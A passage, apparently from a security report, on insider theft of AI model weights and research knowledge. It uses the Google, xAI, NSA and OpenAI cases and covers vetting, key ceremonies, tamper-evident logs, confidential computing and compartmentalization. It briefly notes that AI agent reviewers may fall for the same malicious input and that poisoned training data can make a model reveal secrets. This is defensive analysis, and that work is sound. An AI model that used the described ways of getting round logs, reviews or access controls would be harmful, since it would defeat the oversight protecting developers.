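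Google monitored certain data transfers and logged employees' uploads. It also compared where a person logged in with where their badge opened a door. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to his US office.

Google noticed some files that Ding uploaded from China on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work and that he had no plans to leave the company. On December 8, he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, or that he was running an AI start-up in Shanghai. On December 14, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

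Ding resigned on December 26. Google did not suspend his access, lock his laptop or search his past activity until it learned, around December 29, that he had presented himself as the start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The search found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. If Google had run it on December 8, it would have found the main theft three weeks earlier, though still seven months after Ding finished it. As at Société Générale, the investigator had accepted the suspect's explanation, and outside information showed that it was false.

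A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he had signed the statement. The files were already in his personal account, so cutting his access to Google's network would not have protected them.

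In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the outcome may deter others less than the charges did.

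### Xuechen Li at xAI

The account of Li comes from xAI, which is suing him. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on August 19. On August 1, his last day, he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

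xAI discovered the copying on August 11, in a routine review of logs from security software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. The software had evidently recorded the upload without stopping it, and 17 days passed before anyone acted on the record. If xAI had reviewed the logs when Li resigned, it would have found an upload three days old while he was still an employee. Instead it sent him a demand letter ten days after he had left. According to xAI, he changed the password of the most important account the same day and later said he could not remember it. xAI also says that he admitted the copying in writing and in person, with his lawyer present.

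In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring at least eight xAI employees to get at xAI's secrets (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). A later version of the complaint, described by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, alleges that Li uploaded all the source code of Grok, xAI's model, to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts. It also alleges that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code for xAI's infrastructure with AirDrop, which sends files wirelessly between nearby Apple devices. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike*, OpenAI argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the secrets.

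If the allegation about Fraiture is true, he used AirDrop, which sends files directly from one device to another, so an egress limit on the company's servers would not have covered the transfer. A developer has to block AirDrop on laptops or keep the files off them.

### Copying before notice

Revoking access stops people from using it after they leave, but it doesn't affect files they already have. Employees who resign choose when to do so, and can copy files before giving notice. Ding finished his main uploads almost eight months before he gave notice, and Li allegedly made his uploads three days before giving notice.

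Some developers may want to cut access the moment someone resigns. Suppose half of all thefts are spread evenly over leavers' last 30 days, and everyone gives 14 days' notice. Then about 23 percent of all thefts (0.5 × 14/30) happen after notice, and cutting access immediately could prevent at most that share. It would prevent fewer in practice, because a thief who knew the rule would copy the files before resigning.

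The employer also learns late that someone is leaving. The Department of Justice's indictment of Wang, a former Apple engineer, alleges that he accepted a job with a competitor developing self-driving cars more than four months before he resigned. He did not say in his exit interview where he was going, and Apple reviewed the access logs the month after he left.

Model weights are somewhat better protected than documents against theft by departing staff. Ding's method of pasting text into notes would not work for a terabyte of weights, and a strict limit on outgoing data could force a thief to start copying months before leaving, or days before if the copy is well compressed. Developers cannot stop researchers from leaving with what they remember.

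### Reviewing what a leaver has downloaded

Cappelli advised that when someone resigns, the company review the previous 30 days of their removable media use and the email they sent outside the company. This takes little effort and would have found Li's alleged upload, but it would have missed almost everything Ding took.

| Period reviewed before notice | Ding's uploads it would cover | Li's alleged upload |
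|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Only those from December 2023 | Yes |
| 90 days | Only those from December 2023 | Yes |
| One year | Also the last few months of the main theft | Yes |
| Two years | All of them | Yes |

The table assumes that the reviewer recognises the uploads. Reviewing a long period is possible only if the developer keeps its logs for that long, as Google did, and stores them where the employee can't delete them. For people who could reach weights, software can search two years of records for uploads to personal accounts, full copies of code repositories and reads of weight files by unapproved programs, so a person needs to look only at what it finds. Any unexplained upload should trigger the same search at once, whether or not the employee is leaving.

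A review cannot undo the copying, but doing it quickly may limit the harm if the thief hasn't passed the files on. In January 2024, the FBI found more than 1,000 of Google's confidential files in Ding's personal account. This showed what he had taken, but it didn't rule out the possibility that someone else had a copy.

### Treating leavers as suspects

In the earlier illustration, 1,499 of every 1,500 leavers are honest, and how a company treats them affects those who stay. If people expect to be interrogated when they resign, they will hide their plans for longer and give less notice, so the employer will know less about who is about to leave.

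US employers often disable workers' accounts before telling them they have lost their jobs. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) calls the practice neither generous nor humane, but says it follows from the risk. That argument is strongest for dismissals, where the person may be angry and has had no reason to prepare. Someone who resigns has had weeks to copy files, so locking them out of everything adds less security and is just as insulting.

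A developer can avoid singling anyone out by applying one rule to everybody who resigns. Access to weights and other critical systems ends the same day, software reviews the logs, and email and ordinary documents stay open for the handover. This disrupts little work if few people have access. If 15 percent of a 20-person group leave each year, three people each lose two weeks of access to the weights, and colleagues can run any remaining jobs for them. If the company instead locked all 150 people who leave each year out of all their work for two weeks, it would lose 300 weeks of work a year.

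## The administrators who build and run the controls

Limiting access to model weights moves trust from a large group of researchers to a small group of administrators, the people who build, configure or run the systems that enforce access rules. Every control on the weights has someone who can change it. One engineer maintains the rules for who may open a checkpoint, another can raise the egress limit, and a third looks after the logs. Whoever runs the system that cancels departing employees' access could leave an account open.

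Suppose a developer has put 200 researchers behind interfaces that let one theft attempt in 100 succeed, while 15 administrators could get around the controls nine times in ten. If one person in 5,000 tries each year,

expected thefts per year = 0.0002 × (200 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.9) = 0.0031

or about one every 320 years. The administrators account for 87 percent of that. Perfecting the researchers' interface would remove only the other 13 percent, whereas cutting the administrators' success rate to one in five would reduce the total by two-thirds.

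### Who is left

| Administrator | How they could reach the weights or hide a theft | What can limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Add their own account to an authorised group, or register a new security key on a colleague's account | Approval by another team, a waiting period and a notice to the account's owner |
| Key | Copy or use the key that decrypts the weights | Hardware that never releases the key, and shared custody |
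| Log | Delete the record of a theft or stop collecting records | A copy that somebody else holds |
| Build system | Add code to a program after colleagues have reviewed it | Signature checks, and a second build on separate machines to compare |
| Cluster | Read the memory of machines that run the model | Confidential computing |
| Cloud provider | Do the same from another company, or tamper with the machines | Confidential computing on tamper-resistant hardware |

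Identity administrators can defeat more controls than most other administrators can. One who registers a new security key on an approver's account can request access to the weights and then approve the request as the approver, satisfying a two-person rule alone. In a small company, the same few engineers may hold several of the jobs in the table.

Some of the people who must be trusted work outside the company or outrank its administrators. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Their draft also lets a company's chief security officer certify the company's own secure rooms, and they list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. RAND advises developers to tell staff how to report suspected improper access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI,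 if a senior official is involved.

### Edward Snowden's access

Edward Snowden, who leaked secret US surveillance programmes to the press in 2013, was a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA). He held a top-secret clearance, and the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, said that no red flags went up during the theft, Rappler reported. According to an NBC News report relayed by the civil-liberties blog Privacy SOS, Snowden could create and modify other people's user profiles, and he used those of people with higher clearances to collect documents. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) estimates that he took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

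If the NBC account is right, limiting each person to the files they needed could not have stopped him, because the system checked the profile he had borrowed. A log of who opened each file would have recorded the profile's owner instead of him.

In June 2013, Alexander said that about 1,000 administrators had that level of authority in certain parts of the network and that most were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). He announced a two-person rule, under which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter them. Alexander warned that the change would take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the US Navy had reacted similarly after John Walker sold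 its encryption keys.

Two months later, Alexander said the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent and automating most of their work, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). That would leave about 100 people, which would make two-person control less expensive. Schneier's *Protecting Against Leakers* points out that two-person control can double personnel costs. Pairing up 1,000 administrators could take 1,000 more staff, while pairing up 100 would take at most 100. Schneier considered limiting the number of trusted people the best defence.

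Automation also needs administrators. An engineer who can edit a script that does the work of 900 people has more power than any of those people had. A developer today might give the work to AI agents, with one acting and another reviewing. Gekker and colleagues warn that this is weaker than two people, because agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and may fall for the same malicious input.

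### What auditors found at the NSA

The Pentagon's auditors examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA began after the leak.

| Measure | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove privileges that people did not need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
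| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

The agency could not document how many privileged users it had before or after the supposed cut. It had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet it no longer had. In mid-2013, it revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply with a reason, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the total then rose steadily.

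The agency also had no reliable count of the people allowed to use removable media, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. In January 2014, it asked everyone who wanted this permission to apply. It then reported a reduction by comparing the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it could not support. The number of approved people grew over the following year.

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) described the audit as showing that the NSA had cut its number of system administrators. The auditors accepted that the agency had removed unneeded privileges, but the public version of their report blacks out the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how close the agency came to 90 percent.

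The auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but the auditors found that some of those were only partly finished. A senior technology official at the agency told them that it had been more concerned with acting than with first assessing specific risks. In its reply, the NSA called its progress in a short time a good news story and said that nobody could eliminate insider risk entirely, which the auditors accepted.

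Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks* reports that the NSA's inspector general found the agency had still not correctly introduced the two-person rule at data centres by the end of March 2018, nearly five years after Alexander announced it. According to the security company Sophos, the same audit found that system security plans were "often inaccurate and/or incomplete" and that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses.

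These audits show how slowly a large agency carried out its plans, but they don't show how many thefts the measures would have prevented. An AI developer has far fewer sites to fix, but it can still make the NSA's first mistake by announcing a cut before it has an exact list of the people it is cutting.

### Keys that administrators cannot copy

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally. An administrator can send it data to decrypt but cannot extract the key.

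Someone has to set up the device. For their most important keys, organisations do this in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, holds one about four times a year to use the key that underpins the security of internet names. Staff open safes that contain the HSM and its smart cards. At least three of the seven officers assigned to the site must take part to activate the device, and everyone follows a published script while cameras record and stream the ceremony. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days.

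An AI developer could create the master key for its weights this way, with custodians from different teams. However, the ceremony only protects the key from being copied. An administrator who is allowed to use the HSM can have it unlock the weights and then copy them from the server's memory. A thief with a stolen key could unlock the weights anywhere without being seen, but this administrator has to go through the HSM each time, and it can count requests, limit them and require a second person's approval.

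RAND's SL5 "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out recovering lost keys, also reduces reliance on administrators, because any recovery procedure would need administrators of its own. However, losing the key could mean losing the model.

A developer could reduce that danger by keeping three copies of the weights at separate sites under separate keys. If each key had a 1 percent chance of loss in a year and the losses were independent, all three would be lost in the same year about once in a million years. But the developer would need three sets of custodians, and a thief could steal the weights by compromising any one set.

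### Logs that their keepers cannot alter

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can change it without leaving a sign. The usual method is to store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one. If an administrator alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the developer regularly sends the latest one to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as an external auditor. The fingerprints in a rewritten log would then not match the one the auditor holds.

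At SL4, RAND goes further and calls for hardware that prevents records from being edited. The system sends its records to a separate network through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only, so an administrator of the original system can't change them through the link.

Neither method helps if the system never records the event. An administrator who stops collection for ten minutes leaves a gap but alters no entries. Numbering the entries makes missing ones visible, and if the system sends a signal every few seconds, the receiving network can raise an alarm when the signal stops. RAND also suggests using monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, so that a thief would not know everything they had to switch off. The few people who run those systems must still be trusted.

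### Running only reviewed software

A cluster administrator who cannot open the weights directly might start a program that can. Google addresses this problem with Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centres, and the check runs before a program starts. The owners of each service set a policy, which can require that the program's source code is in the company's repository, that someone other than the author reviewed it, and that the official build system produced the program from that code. A program altered by hand lacks a valid build record, so Borg refuses to run it. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but doing so alerts others.

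The check depends on the quality of the review. At SL3, RAND warns that engineers must have no way to bypass review, such as a command that forces a change through. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change to the code that handles weights. Otherwise, an outsider who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives more people time to look at the change. If ten colleagues see it and each independently has a one in ten chance of spotting the problem, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10).

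Changes to access rules need review, as changes to code do. If an engineer can both propose and approve raising an egress limit from 1 to 100 megabits per second for a weekend data migration, the limit does not protect the weights from that engineer. The AI developer can require approval from the team responsible for the weights, and have a separate system compare the live setting with the approved one and raise an alarm if they differ.

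The repository that stores those rules has administrators too, so adding reviewers does not fully solve the problem. The developer can instead divide duties among administrators, as banks do among trading staff. For example, identity administrators could be prevented from editing the record of identity changes. A thief would then need help from another group. The final check can be built into hardware or run by an outside organisation, so that no staff member can change it quickly.

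### Hiding weights from the machine's operator

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a model has to decrypt them to run. Whoever controls the server can normally read its memory at that point. Confidential computing closes this gap by running the model in a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. For model weights, it works roughly as follows:

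1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. When the AI chip starts, it takes a fingerprint of its own software and signs it with a secret key built in at manufacture. This proof is called attestation.
3. A key service compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.
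5. The chip encrypts the answers before they leave the protected area.

An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's conditions include that the approved program must never output the weights or their key, and that the protected area must resist physical attack.

Gekker and colleagues report that the main cloud providers and chip makers now offer the technology. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. But production systems are still well behind demonstrations, most work covers running models rather than training them, and different chips have no common attestation format.

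Thiergart and colleagues list further gaps between commercial chips and what SL5 requires. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and the checking of code depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protection could undermine the AI chip's. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC avoids this by having the AI chip control its own memory, so the main processor doesn't need to be trusted.

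Commercial products also aren't designed to stop physical attacks, which matters most for data-centre staff who can open a machine and attach a probe. Current products don't stop someone from combining approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, either. Developers can't fix the hardware gaps quickly, because chip makers have to design the fixes into a chip years before it ships.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, to process requests that are too demanding for a phone while keeping its own administrators out. Apple publishes the server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and outside researchers can inspect the software. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software from that log can open it. The servers have no remote login for staff and delete the user's data after answering.

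Apple designs the chips and writes the software, so users still have to trust the company to some extent. But an insider who wanted to read users' requests would have to put malicious software in a public log, where researchers might find it.

An AI developer protecting its own weights lacks an important part of Apple's design, the millions of phones that independently check a server and will not connect if it is unapproved. Instead, the developer's own key service controls which servers are accepted, so whoever edits its list of approved software can let in a program that copies the weights. The developer could get closer to Apple's arrangement by requiring an outside organisation to approve changes to the list.

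### Secure weight modules

RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices that hold the model as well as its keys. Gekker and colleagues call the idea a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure.

The main argument for a secure weight module is that even advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions. It would store the weights in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would keep them away from the part that handles inputs and outputs. A cluster administrator could send the device a question, but the hardware would include no command for reading the weights. The simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that it works as intended.

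No such device exists yet. Gekker and colleagues think a full version is probably several years from production. They cite estimates from leading firms that making hardware resist tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to four years. They suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10 percent. The device also would not stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers.

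Even with a secure weight module, a developer would still have to trust some people. If the developer cannot train the model inside the devices, RAND proposes training it on an isolated network and loading the finished weights from there, so that network's administrators could still access the weights. Somebody also has to hold the keys that prove a device is genuine. In today's confidential computing, the chip maker holds them by default, but Gekker and colleagues say secure weight modules may need a different arrangement.

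### Where vetting fits best

Once a developer has used technical controls to remove most other people's ability to steal, vetting is most useful for the administrators who can still do so. In the opening illustration, they are 15 of 215 people but account for 87 percent of the risk. Reassessment that stopped half of the would-be thieves among them would cut the total risk by 44 percent. Extending it to all 200 researchers would add only about six percentage points to that reduction.

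Frequent checks are also practical for such a small group because they raise few false alarms. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems, more than twice as often as the SL5 draft requires for weight custodians.

In addition to screening, RAND recommends a programme at SL4 like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons, with some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. At SL5, people who handle sensitive material also get physical protection, which makes them harder to threaten or extort. Colleagues can also help by noticing worrying behaviour. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

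Vetting cannot replace the technical limits on administrators, since Snowden had passed the government's checks. Attackers may also focus on the administrators, as they would on the few people a zero-trust system lets through. If that made each of the 15 ten times as likely to attempt a theft, thefts would rise from the original one every 320 years to about one every 160, even if two-person control had cut the administrators' success rate to one in five. RAND advises treating details of the weight security system as sensitive, and a developer can include its administrators' names among them.

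The developer also has to trust the staff who do the vetting. They know which colleagues have debts or frightened relatives, information a foreign intelligence service would want, and they could clear an accomplice. The developer can have one person investigate and another judge the findings, as US agencies do, and have someone outside the security team vet them both.

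## What access controls cannot protect: knowledge, documents and conversations

Even if every administrator is honest and every control on the weights works, a developer's training methods can still leak, because its staff know them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this kind of knowledge, termed "algorithmic insights". Some insights apply during training, such as a better way to clean data. Others improve a finished model's answers or make it cheaper to run.

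### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Suppose a researcher can explain a new training method in 300 words. The text takes up about two kilobytes, one 500-millionth the size of a one-terabyte model. RAND's output-limited server, which sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, could send it in 18 seconds. The researcher could also bypass the server by describing the method in a phone call, photographing it on a screen or memorizing it.

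Some insights are much larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that even an insight like the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard call or a chat at a party.

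Unlike stolen weights, a stolen technique helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival using methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing for the same result. A developer can also lose its advantage without any theft, since other researchers may discover the same technique within weeks.

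### Why experts worried most about people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways to get at this knowledge, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on weights. Of the six they added, three involve surveillance, including reading over someone's shoulder. The others are former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

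In 2025, twenty experts judged how feasible each route was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and they rated human routes as highly feasible for all five. An amateur with $1,000 may be unable to break into a storage cluster but can still befriend a talkative engineer at a conference. The experts also considered accidental disclosures by staff a major risk.

The experts RAND interviewed about weights disagreed on how feasible such routes are, but those consulted about insights overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main risks. The latter panel was small, with only three members who had expertise in human intelligence attacks and only one with expertise in AI research. Their ratings are opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of actual attacks.

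### Dividing what people know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defence. The developer divides sensitive knowledge into areas, gives people access only to the areas they need, and limits how many people have complete knowledge. The proposal includes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match RAND's classes of attacker and supplement the security levels for model weights.

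| Level | How the developer divides knowledge | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement | Noticeable: no personal devices or removable drives for research, and clear desks in sensitive areas |
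| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart | Major: remote work only from approved places, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships, and screening on leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | Severe: no remote work on insights, travel restrictions and living quarters on site |

The descriptions of disruption are judgements, and nobody has measured how much research a developer would lose at each level. If 200 researchers can all discuss their work with one another, there are 19,900 possible pairs. Splitting them into ten compartments of 20 leaves 1,900. That cuts off about nine in ten possible conversations, both those a thief could exploit and those that might have produced a new idea.

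The experts disagreed about whether the added security justifies these drawbacks, though most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that the drawbacks were large. Their opinions on physical measures such as soundproof rooms depended partly on their careers. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that such measures were necessary or cost-effective, while most people from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

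Compartments can reduce how much leaks reveal. Suppose 1,000 researchers all know ten secret techniques, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of leaking everything they know. The developer would lose an average of two techniques a year (1,000 × 0.0002 × 10). If each researcher knew only one, the average would fall to 0.2.

In practice, some people have to combine the techniques. If 50 of the 1,000 still know all ten,

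expected techniques lost per year = 0.0002 × (950 × 1 + 50 × 10) = 0.29

Those 50 people account for about a third of the loss. The ISL5 rule against belonging to several top compartments would remove this group, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the rule particularly challenging in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

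In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over an attempt to eavesdrop. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on September 30. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. The company determined that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to use the room, but cameras had recorded him near it on several dates.

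According to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), Alfozan allegedly asked a productivity tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations before September 28. On October 5, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his unattended bag, which held his ID and a second, similar recorder. He was arrested four days later.

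He also used an AI tool meant for staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing described in a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He allegedly searched for which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

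Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). TechSpot reported in October that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

Whether he was spying for anyone is in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. On November 24, the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody,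 according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

### Which measures could have mattered

If the allegations are true, approvals, egress limits and research interfaces around the weights made no difference, because the recorder was meant to capture speech. It did help that staff found the device within about two days and had camera footage to study.

A door lock that admitted only authorised people might have prevented the episode. OpenAI had a rule about who could use the room, but if the complaint is right, it did not keep Alfozan out on October 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include monitoring for unexpected radio signals and unapproved connected devices, but only from ISL4. A developer that met ISL3, the level meant to stop insiders, could therefore lack this monitoring.

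The AI tool could also have helped stop the alleged plan. An engineer on a product team rarely needs to know which executives will meet foreign ministers, so the tool could have refused to answer or alerted the security team.

Reassessment would have had little evidence to draw on. Under the SL5 draft's 18-month interval for ordinary staff, Alfozan's first rescreening would have been due in January 2027. He also appeared settled in the United States. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, he had lived there for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview the following month.

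The most relevant warning sign was a foreign contact. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the engineer exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to return for a job on an AI project. The SL5 draft requires staff in sensitive jobs to report such contacts, but a company cannot read private messages, so it depends on employees to be honest. Job offers from abroad are also common among AI engineers, and treating each one as a sign of spying would cast suspicion on many innocent people.

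Researchers told Nextgov that the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on what staff can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*). That conclusion fits the AI tool and the confidential files better than the recorder, because Alfozan already had no permission to attend the meetings.

### A code repository that AI agents can search

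Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had worried for years about how widely information was available inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

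The repository's size and complexity may once have helped protect it. Suppose it holds 100 million lines, each about ten tokens long. A person reading 100 lines a minute would need more than eight working years to read it all. An AI agent could do so for about $5,000 at RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, and could search for a particular technique for much less. AsiaOne makes the same point about agents but gives no cost estimate.

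OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five people also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The Financial Times had reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was limiting who could know about sensitive projects. While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues on the project. Outsiders cannot tell how much sensitive material remains in the shared repository.

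Internal AI tools can also undo compartments a developer has built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show people information they are not authorised to see. Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions does not help if the developer trained it on secret documents, because it may then repeat their contents without opening a file. ISL2 therefore includes limits on using insights as training data.

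### Why reassessment does more for knowledge

Once someone knows a technique, the developer can do little to stop them from repeating it, so s, the chance that an attempt to leak it succeeds, is close to 1. Need-to-know rules can still reduce N, the number of people who could leak the technique, and reassessment is one of the few ways to reduce p, the chance that any one of them tries. With model weights, a developer can make s very small for most staff and rely much less on judging them.

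Reassessment also has more time to catch someone who passes on research than someone who steals weights, because a research leaker, like the spies in Herbig's study, has something new to offer every few months. Catching them late still protects everything they have not yet learned. If staff are rescreened every 13 months and each check catches four in five leakers, a leaker would be caught after about ten months on average. If each check caught only one in five, the average would be nearly five years. The fact that some spies passed their polygraph tests suggests that the lower catch rate is a real possibility.

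Background checks do not identify loyal staff who talk too freely. For them, security training and a smaller stock of secrets are more useful.

Checks for debt or foreign influence would probably also miss people who share information on principle. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). Need-to-know rules limit such disclosures, but they also hide dangerous work from colleagues who might object to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected whistleblower channels from ISL2 onwards, which let staff raise concerns without taking documents outside.

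Developers can concentrate their checks on the people who belong to several compartments. In the earlier illustration, stopping one of the 50 people who know all ten techniques prevents ten times as much loss as stopping a colleague who knows only one.

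## What each approach buys for its cost

Rechecking the few people who know the most costs little, and even rescreening everyone who can access the model weights costs much less than rebuilding the systems that store them. But rescreening also removes much less of the risk. A developer can compare the two approaches by dividing each measure's yearly cost by the number of thefts it prevents per year. Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so the calculation is most useful for finding which ones most affect the result.

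### What reassessment costs

The US government publishes its prices. DCSA (2025), which investigates people for security clearances, set these rates for the year that began on October 1, 2026:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Tier 5 investigation, the kind a Top Secret clearance needs | $5,890 |
| Tier 5 reinvestigation | $3,230 |
| Continuous vetting | $83.40 a year |
| Interview with the person | $1,139 |
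| Interview with someone who knows them | $424 |
| Search of public online information | $280 |
| Credit check | $12 |

The vetting subscription includes follow-up on alerts. The Pentagon pays $350 more for an investigation and $11.40 more a year for vetting because DCSA also judges the results. NIH's *For Administrators* lists price increases of 10 percent for investigations and 3 percent for vetting in the previous year, and DCSA then held its prices steady.

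DCSA sells these services to government agencies, so an AI developer without a government partnership has to hire commercial investigators. The usual commercial check is closest to DCSA's lower tiers, which cost $197 to $455. A deeper rescreening might include an interview, conversations with two people who know the employee, and a credit check. Together these cost $1,999 at DCSA's prices, so $2,000 is a reasonable assumption for a private rescreening. Commercial investigators can't search government files, so they might find less for the same money.

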